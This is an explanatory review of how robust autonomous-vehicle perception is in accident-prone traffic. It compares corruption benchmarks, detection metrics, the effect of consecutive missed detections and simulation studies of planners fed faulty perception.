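# Robustness of autonomous-vehicle perception in accident-prone traffic: benchmarks, their gaps, and the evidence from simulation and physical trials

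## How an autonomous vehicle perceives and decides, and what makes a scenario accident-prone

In an autonomous vehicle, software does all the steering, accelerating and braking. To do this, it needs a continuous estimate of what is around the vehicle, where each object is and how it is moving. The perception system produces this estimate, which it learns to do from large collections of recorded driving in which people have labelled the cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Nearly all of that driving is uneventful, with few situations in which a perception error could kill someone. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks (shared test sets with fixed scoring rules) that concentrate on these situations, and developers also test whole vehicles in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads.

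### From the sensors to the brakes

In an ordinary city scenario, the autonomous vehicle under test (the "ego vehicle") is driving at 50 km/h past parked vehicles when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 25 metres ahead. The car covers 13.9 metres a second, so the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed, assuming constant speeds) is 1.8 seconds. Braking hard, at 7.6 metres per second squared, the car needs 12.7 metres to stop. That leaves 12.3 metres, or about 0.9 seconds, for everything that has to happen before braking begins.

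The cars that recorded *nuScenes*, one of the field's standard benchmarks, each had six cameras, five radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses (Caesar, Bankiti et al., 2019). Cameras capture colour and edges, which helps in telling a person from a post, but they measure distance poorly. Lidar is accurate in three dimensions, but its data are sparse and its range typically ends between 50 and 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed directly, but its data are even sparser. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the van blocks the view of both cameras and lidar, so the first useful frame may contain only a shoulder, a leg and a handful of laser points.

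A detector uses this data to produce a three-dimensional box with a class label ("pedestrian") and a confidence score. Tracking then links the boxes from successive frames to the same person, which improves the velocity estimate but takes time. When Caesar and colleagues gave a lidar detector a single laser sweep, its velocity error, averaged over object classes, was 1.21 metres per second, not far below walking pace. With five sweeps, about a quarter of a second of data, the error fell to 0.34 metres per second. Prediction software extrapolates the track to estimate whether the pedestrian will enter the lane. The planner chooses a path and speed, here presumably full braking, and the controller converts this plan into brake pressure and steering angle.

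Errors early in this chain affect the later stages. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) models this as R = DP(W + E), where R is the vehicle's response, DP is the driving policy (roughly the planner), W is the world and E is the perception error. The paper sorts these errors into four kinds: missed detections (false negatives), detections of nonexistent objects, misclassifications, and errors in an object's position, size or speed.

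When the view is blocked, even a good perception system gets little information. *CarlaNCAP* (2025) simulates pedestrian and cyclist tests from Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, including one in which a child emerges from behind an obstruction. The ego vehicle could detect the child 13.97% of the time and avoided a collision in 65.63% of the runs. At 55 km/h, the child was visible in 5.12% of frames, mostly the last ones before impact.

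The design just described is modular, with separate software for each stage. An end-to-end driving model instead learns to map sensor data to a planned path or to controls, with few or no hand-built stages between. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys both. In a modular system, each part has a clear objective and engineers can locate failures. If the car hits the pedestrian, they can tell from the log whether there was no box, a box with the wrong velocity, or a sound estimate and a bad plan. The weakness of modular systems is in how the stages connect. Developers may tune a detector for a score that has little to do with planning, and the planner may work from delayed or simplified data. End-to-end training optimises the whole model for the final driving behaviour. Many such models still contain recognisable detection and prediction components,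 so the two designs differ less than the name "end-to-end" suggests. But a detection benchmark cannot score a model that outputs only a path.

### Accident-prone, rare, hard to see, unavoidable

An accident-prone scenario is a traffic situation in which a collision is likely unless the ego vehicle reacts correctly and in time. "Safety-critical" is the common synonym, but definitions vary. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a systematic review, defines critical scenarios by their potential risk of harm. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) requires a collision, a near-collision or an extreme manoeuvre, but then treats "corner case" and "long-tail event" as equivalents. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues,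 2025) says that no clear definition exists and proposes a broad one that includes severe weather, sensor noise and deliberate attacks on the software as well as accident situations.

A scenario can be rare, dangerous or hard to perceive, and these properties don't always occur together. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) defines an edge case as a novel or rare situation that still needs specific design attention, and gives the first e-scooters as an example. An unfamiliar scooter leaning against a wall is unusual but harmless, whereas pedestrians stepping out from behind vans are a common danger. A detector may miss a person in fog on the far pavement even though that person is nowhere near the car's path. Corruption tests, which degrade sensor data in controlled ways, measure this difficulty of perception whether or not a crash is likely.

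In some scenarios, no reaction could prevent a collision, and the vehicle can only reduce the harm. If a pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car will still hit them at about 23 km/h even if it brakes fully at that instant.

Whether a crash counts as unavoidable depends on the driver used for comparison. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, includes two models of a competent human driver for judging whether a crash was preventable. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) applied both models to 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in and the human driver had avoided a collision. One model crashed in three of these cases. The other braked substantially earlier than the human drivers had, and may be overly cautious.

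The slower model allows 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds before braking starts. The regulation does not apply this model to pedestrians, but the same calculation works for them. With that delay, the car in the example needs 28.7 metres to stop and has only 25, so the collision would count as unpreventable. If the driver had slowed to 40 km/h when approaching the parked vehicles, the car would have needed only 21 metres. A collision classed as unpreventable can therefore still result from a mistake made before the pedestrian came into view.

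### Robustness, accuracy and safety

Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or situations differ from those seen in training. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute, keeps it apart from accuracy, which is closeness to the true values, and notes that the two can be in tension. Suppose one detector finds 90% of pedestrians in daylight and 60% at dusk, while another finds 80% and 78%. On a test set that is nine-tenths daylight the first averages 87% and the second just under 80%. The first wins on average accuracy and the second is more robust. (A detector that was equally bad in all conditions would be robust too, in a useless way.)

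Safety is a property of the whole vehicle in traffic. NIST defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. Li and colleagues point out that a detector error does not necessarily create such a danger. A car with a flawless detector can still crash if its planner brakes too late. Regulators also judge safety at the level of the vehicle. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026 require manufacturers to demonstrate that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. A draft UN Regulation on approving such vehicles is still open to objection. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to respond, and the draft fails if more than one-fifth of them object.

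### What a detection score measures

Scoring a detector requires a rule for which of its predicted boxes count as correct. The traditional rule uses intersection over union, which is the area or volume shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total they cover together. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 and 0.7 as the usual thresholds. The same position error lowers this score more for small objects. Shifting a car-sized box 4.7 metres long by 30 centimetres along its length leaves an overlap of 0.88. The same shift reduces the overlap to 0.33 for a pedestrian's box 60 centimetres square seen from above, so the detector is given a false alarm and a missed detection even though it found the person. The nuScenes benchmark therefore matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, at thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. *Open-vocabulary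 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that this separates finding an object from measuring its exact extent, which sparse lidar often cannot support. However, at the loosest threshold, a pedestrian placed almost 4 metres from their true position counts as found, and an error that large could place someone in the middle of the lane on the pavement.

Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects the detector finds. Suppose a recording contains four pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes. Ranking the boxes by confidence gives the following running totals.

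| Confidence | Real pedestrian? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A common version multiplies each step in recall by the highest precision at that recall or beyond, then adds the results. Here the four steps are 0.25 each, and the precisions are 1, 1, 0.75 and, for the pedestrian the detector never finds, 0, so average precision is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ≈ 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over object classes. If cars score 0.90 and cyclists 0.80, then with pedestrians at 0.69 the mAP is 0.80. The nuScenes version also averages over the four distance thresholds.

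Average precision summarizes performance across all confidence cut-offs, but a vehicle on the road runs at only one. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) therefore also reports detection counts at a single cut-off. It treats recall as the more critical figure for pedestrians and cyclists, because missing one is worse than detecting one that isn't there. That seems right, although braking hard for a false detection can also cause a crash.

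Every number in the example is the same whether the detector missed someone walking away on the far pavement or the pedestrian stepping out from behind the van.

Averages over classes can also hide large differences between detectors. In the original nuScenes results, a lidar detector and a camera detector had almost the same mAP, 30.5% and 30.4%, but on bicycles the lidar detector scored 1.1% and the camera detector 24.5%. Gamerdinger and colleagues show a similar problem with a single object. In their simulation, a vehicle approaches an intersection and its detector misses the one car on a collision course. Over 28 frames leading up to the crash, the standard F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while their own safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The detector was a statistical stand-in, and the safety score gives the worst miss sixteen times the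 weight of an ordinary one, so a steep fall in the safety score was more or less built in.

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe missed detections and computes average precision only over unoccluded objects that affect the planned path. This metric would exclude a pedestrian for as long as a van hides them.

### Three ways in which time matters

The scores above treat each frame separately, but the danger to the pedestrian develops over a second or two. The scores therefore leave out temporal interaction, a general term with three senses.

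Errors can persist from frame to frame. Suppose the detector runs at ten frames a second and finds the pedestrian in 12 of 16 frames. Recall is 0.75 however the four misses are distributed, but tracking can bridge scattered misses, whereas four in a row at the start use up 0.4 of the 0.9 seconds available. A vehicle can also fail to brake when detection is perfect. Piazzoni and colleagues simulated a jaywalker whom the system detected in every frame, but made the tracker lose the person's identity at random. As the probability of a loss approached one half, the driving software could no longer estimate the jaywalker's velocity, and it did not brake.

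Road users also respond to one another, so the ego vehicle's actions affect what others do next. The pedestrian may notice the car slowing and keep walking, or freeze in the middle of the lane, and the driver behind may brake late.

Finally, recognising a hazard can depend on remembering what happened earlier. If a pedestrian was walking along the pavement two seconds ago and then disappeared behind a parked van, the vehicle has reason to slow down, even though the current frame shows only the van. The nuScenes detection task is a poor test of this because its rules limit a detector to the last half-second of data. Annotators also label an object only if at least one lidar or radar point falls on it, so a fully hidden pedestrian does not count as missed. A newer test in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which evaluates end-to-end models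 that also process language, comes closer because its critical phase begins half a second before a hidden pedestrian emerges.

That test is nevertheless open-loop, meaning that the system's output does not change its next input. The scoring checks whether the planned path would touch a pedestrian who moves along a prespecified route, and the next input is the same however hard the model plans to brake. Open-loop tests are cheap and repeatable, but Guan and colleagues warn that comparing planned paths with recorded ones often fails to measure collision avoidance or recovery from the system's own mistakes. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change its later position and sensor input, so a car that brakes late is closer to the pedestrian in the next frame and has fewer options. Most closed-loop testing takes place in simulation and is therefore subject to the reality gap, the difference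 between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding physical test. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) notes that a simulator that is too benign can create false confidence, while other discrepancies can produce failures that never recur in reality.

Testing on public roads has no such gap, but according to Lambertenghi and colleagues, it takes hundreds of millions of kilometres to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. A software change can also require new evidence. Developers and regulators therefore have to rely on partial evidence, which raises the questions of how much anyone can infer about crashes from a benchmark score and what each kind of test proves, whether on recordings, in simulation, on a track or on the road.

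## Perception under degraded sensor data and unfamiliar objects

Most of what researchers know about perception in bad conditions comes from corruption benchmarks. To make one, they take a labelled dataset recorded in mostly good conditions and run every frame through software that adds fog, blurs the image, deletes laser points or blanks out a camera. They do this at several levels of severity, then compare a detector's scores on the degraded copies with its score on the originals. The original labels usually still apply because the software doesn't change where objects are.

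### How the scores work

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) defines 27 corruptions, each with five severities, and applies them to the validation sets of three driving datasets to create KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C. KITTI-C has only 24 of the corruptions because KITTI lacks some of the information needed for the other three. The corruptions cover weather, sensor faults, motion, distorted objects, and misalignment between cameras and lidar.

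Relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of the clean score that a detector loses:

RCE = (clean score − corrupted score) / clean score

On nuScenes-C, the camera-only detector BEVFormer has an mAP of 41.65 on the clean recordings. In fog, its mAP averages 32.76 over the five severity levels, a 21% drop from its clean score. In snow, its mAP is 5.73, an 86% drop.

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, report the share retained instead. Their benchmark, RoboBEV, degrades the nuScenes camera images in eight ways at three severities. It uses the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes. For each corruption:

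retained share = (NDS at level 1 + level 2 + level 3) / (3 × clean NDS)

They also compute a corruption error relative to a baseline, the camera detector DETR3D. For each corruption, they sum 1 − NDS over the three severities and divide by the same sum for DETR3D. An error below 100% means the detector does better than DETR3D under that corruption.

The two measures can lead to very different conclusions. Sparse4D has a clean NDS of 0.544 and retains 55% of it on average, whereas DETR3D has 0.422 and retains 71%. DETR3D looks much more robust by the share retained, but multiplying each clean score by that share gives both detectors about 0.30 on the corrupted data, and Sparse4D's average corruption error is 100.0%. Choosing DETR3D for its higher retained share would therefore lower the clean NDS by 0.12 without improving the average score on corrupted data.

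Scores from different benchmarks are even harder to compare. DETR3D retains 45% of its NDS under RoboBEV's snow corruption but only 15% of its mAP under Dong and colleagues' snow corruption, although both teams call their version of the dataset nuScenes-C. Part of the difference comes from the metrics, but the two teams also generate the corruptions differently and at different severities. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) therefore treats published corruption scores as context and relies on comparisons within its own runs.

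### Cameras, lidar and both together

Three of the detectors that Dong and colleagues tested on nuScenes-C had the following mAP. A dash means the corruption does not apply to that detector's sensors.

| Condition | BEVFormer (cameras) | CenterPoint (lidar) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41.7 | 59.3 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 5.7 | 55.9 | 62.8 |
| Fog | 32.8 | 43.8 | 54.1 |
| Fast-moving objects | 20.2 | 44.3 | 51.6 |
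| Gaussian noise in images | 15.0 | – | 64.4 |
| Lidar field of view cut | – | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Error in correcting for the car's own motion | – | 11.0 | 27.6 |

Averages over all 27 corruptions don't allow a fair comparison of camera and lidar detectors, because 12 of the corruptions apply to camera detectors and 21 to lidar detectors. Eight affect both sensors: four kinds of weather, moving objects, and three changes to an object's shape or orientation. On those eight, BEVFormer loses an average of 39% of its score on clean data, CenterPoint 14% and BEVFusion 11%.

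Camera detectors do worst partly because they have to infer distance. Xie and colleagues compared one detector's depth estimates on clean and degraded images and found the largest errors in snow and darkness, where its score also fell furthest. Scores generally fell more for detectors with an explicit depth-estimation step than for those without one. Lidar data are noisy even in good conditions, and Dong and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on them may therefore tolerate noise better.

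The serious failures of lidar detectors in the table are geometric. The car moves while the lidar completes a sweep, so software shifts the points to where they would have been at a single instant. A small error in the estimated motion distorts the whole scene and reduces CenterPoint's score by four-fifths.

Snow can harm lidar detection more than the table shows. On KITTI-C, it lowers the score of PV-RCNN, another lidar detector, by 38%. Dong and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the training data, since nuScenes includes bad weather and KITTI has mostly clear skies.

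Fused detectors perform best overall, but they depend more on lidar than on cameras. When Xie and colleagues blanked out all the cameras of a BEVFusion model trained on both sensors, its mAP fell from 0.685 to 0.625. When they instead removed all lidar points except those in the front quarter of the view, it fell to 0.079. The same design trained on cameras alone scores 0.356, so the cameras in the fused version are a poor backup. With every lidar point removed, none of the fused models worked at all. Bad camera data can even make a fused model less accurate than lidar alone. In simulated darkness, the fused model's NDS was 0.679, slightly below the 0.693 of a lidar-only version.

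In *MSC-Bench*, Hao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested six camera-lidar fusion detectors on nuScenes data with 16 corruptions, six of which combine a camera fault with a lidar fault. A few dead cameras, dropped camera frames or incomplete laser returns had little effect alone, but combining either camera fault with incomplete laser returns lowered scores substantially. Removing some of the lidar's beams was damaging even with perfect cameras. Is-Fusion had the best nuScenes detection score (NDS) on clean data, 74.0, and retained 62% of it on average under corruption. CMT scored 72.9 on clean data and retained 67%, so its absolute score under corruption was also higher.

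In fog, the six detectors' performance held steady at 300 and 150 metres of visibility but dropped sharply at 50 metres, a threshold that the averages don't show.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that deliberate attacks on sensor data can also defeat systems that combine cameras with radar.

### Training on the test

In 2023, rain on KITTI-C cut the score of the fused detector Focals Conv from 85.9 to 41.3. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a new detector built on Focals Conv. Its score falls only from 88.1 to 86.8 in rain and to 85.5 in snow, which suggests that synthetic bad weather is close to a solved problem.

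However, its image encoder had already been trained on that weather. Song and colleagues pretrained it to reconstruct clean driving images from ones degraded with the benchmark's own corruption types. With a general-purpose encoder instead, the rain score is 56.8. The pretraining also trained the encoder on driving images, so the corruptions may not account for all 30 points, but they probably account for many of them. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly trains its lidar detector on the same six kinds of corruption used in the test, with equal numbers of clean and corrupted frames.

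Xie and colleagues object that training on the corruptions defeats the purpose of the benchmark, but they tested its effect anyway. Such training can teach a detector to handle a familiar kind of noise, and it doubled DETR3D's NDS in snow, from 0.19 to 0.38. It cannot replace missing images, however. NDS rose only from 0.286 to 0.296 with cameras missing, and it fell slightly with frames missing.

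A manufacturer can reasonably train on foggy images, but the resulting score is evidence about the listed corruptions and provides little evidence about one that nobody simulated. Song and colleagues' detector still performs poorly on some of the listed corruptions. On nuScenes-C, its mAP drops from 70.5 to 47 when the lidar loses part of its field of view, and to 48 when the correction for the car's own motion is off.

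### Objects outside the class list

A corruption changes how a familiar object looks, whereas an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress on the motorway, may have no matching class in the detector. A standard detector uses a fixed list of classes (ten in the nuScenes benchmark), and "mattress" is not among them, so it may miss the mattress or label it a car. Li and colleagues group unusual objects with bad weather and sensor noise as departures from the training data, but unusual objects need a different remedy, because cleaning up the image won't help if the detector has no suitable class for them.

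The object distortions of Dong and colleagues partly test how detectors handle unfamiliar objects. They stretch, shear or rotate a labelled object together with its laser points to imitate unusual shapes and angles. Shearing lowers PV-RCNN's score by 43% on KITTI-C but CenterPoint's by only 16% on nuScenes-C. The scoring rules may explain some of that gap, since KITTI requires a 0.7 overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes, while nuScenes requires only that their centres be close. The distorted objects still belong to the detector's existing classes, so the distortions don't test how it handles objects outside them.

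CODA, a 2022 dataset, contains 1,500 scenes from real driving, with about four unusual objects in each. Standard detectors trained on large driving datasets had an average recall of at most 12.8% on these objects. Road-anomaly datasets such as SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) set a related task, in which the software marks every pixel that belongs to no known class. The software doesn't have to identify the object, but the marked pixels don't give its distance or speed, or show whether it is something harmless like a plastic bag. A planner needs all of this information to decide whether to brake or drive on.

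These datasets are usually small because, as Dong and colleagues point out, odd objects are rare and expensive to collect. Scores on them also become outdated quickly, since an object stops being unfamiliar once the training data includes enough examples of it.

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a NIST study, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) still list unfamiliar objects as an open problem and call training on vast amounts of data the only known remedy. "Only" seems too strong, because open-vocabulary detectors accept class names as text. An engineer can add "mattress" without first collecting thousands of examples, but someone still has to think of the object in advance.

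### Synthetic weather against real weather

Fog weakens the laser light returning from objects and scatters some laser light back early, which creates false points close to the car. The lidar simulators used in these benchmarks model both effects, but the camera simulation is cruder. Dong and colleagues used general image effects from an earlier image-classification benchmark, and their severity levels, 1 to 5, don't correspond to any measured visibility. Hao and colleagues specify fog in metres of visibility and snow in millimetres per hour, and match the fog in the images to the fog in the lidar data.

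Because MSC-Bench specifies fog in metres of visibility, its levels can be compared with real fog. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) reports that the DENSE dataset contains about 12,000 samples from more than 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe, with fog that cut visibility to between 20 and 100 metres, and another 1,500 samples from a fog chamber. Two of the three fog levels in MSC-Bench, 300 and 150 metres, are therefore milder than any of the fog in DENSE. The fused detectors held steady only at those two levels.

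Dong and colleagues use synthetic weather rather than only real recordings because real recordings usually come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the training data, so nobody can tell how much of a lower score is due to the weather. They report that detectors behave consistently on their synthetic weather and on real recordings, but accept that some gap between the two is inevitable.

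Xie and colleagues compared the brightness and colour statistics of synthetic images with those of real bad-weather images and found similar trends. This is weak evidence of realism, because the statistics don't capture what makes an image hard for a detector. In their own results, motion blur changed the statistics least of all the corruptions yet lowered scores considerably, while fog and extra brightness changed them visibly but lowered scores the least.

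In their second, better check, they trained a camera detector, FCOS3D, only on daytime recordings and tested it on real night-time ones. Its NDS fell from 0.387 by day to 0.085 at night. Adding synthetic corruptions to the training raised the night score to 0.125, a 46% improvement. The synthetic images must therefore share something with real darkness, but they closed only about an eighth of the gap between day and night. For a detector trained in dry weather and tested in real rain, the gain was smaller, from 0.320 to 0.330.

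In the same experiment, FCOS3D's mAP was 28% lower in real rain than in dry weather. In Dong and colleagues' synthetic rain, FCOS3D lost 46%, even though nuScenes training data include some rain. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different recordings and training sets, but it suggests that synthetic rain can be harsher than the real rain in the dataset. Simulated darkness, however, may well be milder than real darkness. At night FCOS3D kept 22% of its daytime NDS, whereas most of the camera detectors in RoboBEV kept 40% or more in simulated darkness. The night recordings also show different streets and traffic, so darkness may not explain the whole drop. A corruption score could therefore be too pessimistic about some conditions and too optimistic about others, without indicating which.

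### Bad weather without the danger

Dong and colleagues note that problems occur together on real roads, as when a car meets an uncommon object in bad weather. When they added noise to both of Focals Conv's sensor inputs at once, it performed worse than lidar-only detectors. Vassilev and colleagues tested how well image detectors find a stop sign, mostly in simulation, with a qualitative check against recordings from a test vehicle. Fog and low sun reduced detection the most, and a partly hidden sign in bad weather was even harder to detect. MSC-Bench includes six combinations of problems, but each pairs two hardware faults, so none tests a dead camera in fog, for example.

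A larger omission is that corrupting recorded data adds no new near-crashes. Adding fog to a recording makes road users harder to see but does not put any of them in the car's path. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, or about 50 minutes of driving. The 135 corrupted versions total more than 110 hours, but they repeat the same 50 minutes. Li and colleagues accordingly class degraded data as "static" scenarios and accidents as "dynamic" ones.

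The car in the recording also keeps its clear-weather speed, and the road stays dry. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 48 km/h, with a reaction time of one second, needs 26 metres to stop comfortably on dry asphalt and 51 metres on a slippery wet road. If a detector first finds the stop sign at 40 metres, the car can stop comfortably in time only on the dry road. A corruption benchmark would give the detection full credit in both cases, because it only compares the predicted box with the true one. Bad weather reduces the safety margin by delaying detection and lengthening the stop, but the corruption score reflects only the delay.

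### Errors that last

nuScenes measures even the delay only indirectly. Its annotators labelled boxes every half-second, so the 0.9 seconds available in the example of the pedestrian behind the van contain one or two scored frames. The benchmark pools those frames with thousands of others, so consecutive misses in fog count no more than the same number of scattered misses.

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) keeps the frames in sequence. It starts from ten clean clips that Aher recorded in Michigan with a forward-facing camera, each 128 frames (4.3 seconds) long, and applies 12 corruptions to each clip at five severities, producing 600 degraded clips. The clips run at 30 frames a second, so a researcher can see whether a detector's output flickers or disappears for a stretch and compare it frame by frame with the output on the clean clip.

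DRIVE-C has no labelled boxes, however, so the comparison can show that fog changed the detector's output but not whether the original output was correct. Each clip has a "sensor health" value between 0 and 1, which Aher computes from the type and severity of the corruption. Because this value describes only how the software altered the image, a detector might still work well on a clip with a low value. Ten clips from two days in April is also a very small sample. Each degraded clip has a single corruption at a single severity throughout, so none includes a brief event such as sudden glare that blinds the camera for a second.

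Detectors that combine several frames have some protection against brief faults. In RoboBEV, a version of the detector SOLOFusion that used both short and long histories retained 71% of its score when cameras failed, compared with 65% for versions that used only one. Past frames can also carry errors forward. *RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using past frames when images are noisy, on the task of marking vehicles on an overhead map. Using only the current frame gave a 15.5% overlap with the true map. Two methods that merged past and current frames reached 20.2% and 22.3%, and predicting the present from past frames alone reached 30.1%.

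That last result is a little alarming because, as Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge, such a prediction cannot include a car that unexpectedly drives into view or, by the same logic, a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van. Their finished system therefore starts from the prediction and adds what it can recover from the noisy current frame, favouring details that fit the prediction. This approach does well on average in ordinary traffic, where most things on the road continue as before, but accident-prone scenarios are those in which something changes unexpectedly.

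*OccStress* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how errors in a model's input affect the forecasts that a planner would use. The models tested divide the space around the car into small cubes, each either free or occupied by some class of object. They forecast the next three seconds from the current state and up to two seconds of earlier states. The benchmark corrupts the current state, the earlier states, or both, and measures how well the forecasts overlap with what happened. No planner acts on the forecasts, so the benchmark cannot show how long a missed detection must last to cause a crash.

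Ordinary perception errors mattered more than the added corruption. The best forecaster, GenieDrive, scored 42.6 when it started from the true state of the scene. When it started from what a camera system perceived in clean images, it scored 17.8, and corrupting those images lowered the score only to 15.8. The damage that Zheng and colleagues applied by hand to the true states was, if anything, exaggerated. For one forecaster, I²-World, the errors that real perception models make had between 17% and 51% of the effect of that damage.

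The age of the damaged state also mattered. Damaging only the current state lowered the forecasters' scores by 17% to 23%, while damaging only the oldest state that they all used lowered them by about 1% or less. Old errors therefore fade, but this may be because the models make little use of the past. When Zheng and colleagues replaced I²-World's real history with smoothed copies of the current state, its reconstruction of the scene improved slightly, from 81.9 to 83.8. A model that barely uses its history will have no record of a pedestrian who walked behind a van two seconds earlier.

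## Which perception errors lead to a collision

Most perception errors do not affect how a vehicle drives. An error becomes dangerous when it involves an object close enough to the vehicle's path and lasts long enough to keep the planner from braking in time. Researchers find such errors by feeding faulty perception data to a simulated vehicle and counting the collisions. They also calculate how hard a vehicle would have had to brake or swerve because of each error a real detector made.

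### Same recall, different gaps

Suppose a detector runs at ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. A two-state Markov chain is a simple model of when those misses occur. In each frame the detector either finds the pedestrian or misses them, and the chance of switching depends only on the current state. If a miss has a chance q of ending at each new frame, the average miss lasts 1/q frames, and a share (1 − q)^(n−1) of misses last n frames or more. Over a long period, as many misses begin as end. So if the detector misses a share m of all frames, misses of at least n frames begin at a rate, per frame, of

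m × q × (1 − q)^(n−1)

For a gap of a full second, n is 10. With m fixed at 0.1, the result depends enormously on q.

| Average length of a miss | Share of frames missed | Gaps of a second or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 s (every frame independent) | 10% | one in 35 years |
| 0.2 s | 10% | one in 17 minutes |
| 0.5 s | 10% | one in 37 seconds |

All three detectors have a recall of 0.9, and the times apply only if the pedestrian stays in view throughout. Real detectors are unlikely to resemble the first row, because whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame, such as a dark coat or a lamp post, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Even the Markov chain may be too optimistic, because it gives a miss the same chance of ending however long it has lasted, whereas a pedestrian already missed for half a second is probably hard to detect.

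To see what a gap costs, take a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that brakes at 7 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.5 seconds. It covers 7.5 metres before the brakes act and 16.1 metres while braking, so it stops in about 24 metres. If a pedestrian is standing 30 metres ahead, the car stops with 6 metres to spare. If the detector misses the pedestrian for the first second, the car covers another 15 metres before it even starts to react. That leaves 7.5 metres for braking, and the car hits the pedestrian at

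√(15² − 2 × 7 × 7.5) ≈ 11 m/s

or 39 km/h. The longest miss the car can afford is 0.43 seconds, and the impact speed climbs steeply beyond that limit. A miss of half a second already means a collision at 14 km/h.

At ten frames a second, the car can therefore miss four frames in a row and still avoid a collision, but not five. A detector with independent misses fails to see the pedestrian in all of the first five frames in one encounter out of 100,000, compared with one out of 24 for the detector in the bottom row. Timing also matters. The same one-second miss would be harmless if it began when the pedestrian was 60 metres away, because the car would still have 45 metres left.

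### Testing the planner on faulty perception

Piazzoni and colleagues used the same Markov chain in a simulator in 2020. Simulating every pixel and laser pulse takes a lot of computing, so they used a perception error model instead. The model takes the simulator's list of true object positions, deletes or shifts some of the objects, and passes the altered list to the planner. The general model has three parts, which describe how errors vary over time, with the object's position relative to the sensors, and with conditions such as light and fog. The experiments varied only the first part.

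The vehicle ran Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, with Apollo's perception switched off. In the main scenario, the vehicle caught up with another car, which averaged 7, 10 or 15 m/s, and followed it to a red light. The team varied the share of time Apollo could detect the car from none to all, and the average length of each spell up to 10 seconds. Each test had at least 30 runs.

The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate until Apollo was detecting the car about 75% of the time, then levelled off. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Apollo could avoid a collision even when it rarely detected the car, as long as each gap was short. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% would not have prevented more collisions in this scenario unless the gaps also became shorter.

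Short interruptions are not always harmless. In the jaywalking trials described earlier, Apollo failed to brake when the tracker kept losing the pedestrian's identity. Piazzoni and colleagues attribute the difference to the object's position. A car ahead is already in the vehicle's path, so even a brief detection is a reason to brake. A jaywalker is still outside that path, so the vehicle can foresee the conflict only from the person's velocity, which takes an unbroken track to estimate. The team designed this tracking error to replicate the failures behind a fatal crash of an experimental autonomous vehicle in March 2018.

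Random position errors with a standard deviation of up to 12% in distance and 1.5 degrees in direction barely changed how close the vehicle came to the jaywalker. When the pedestrian was instead standing in the middle of the road, Apollo failed even with perfect perception.

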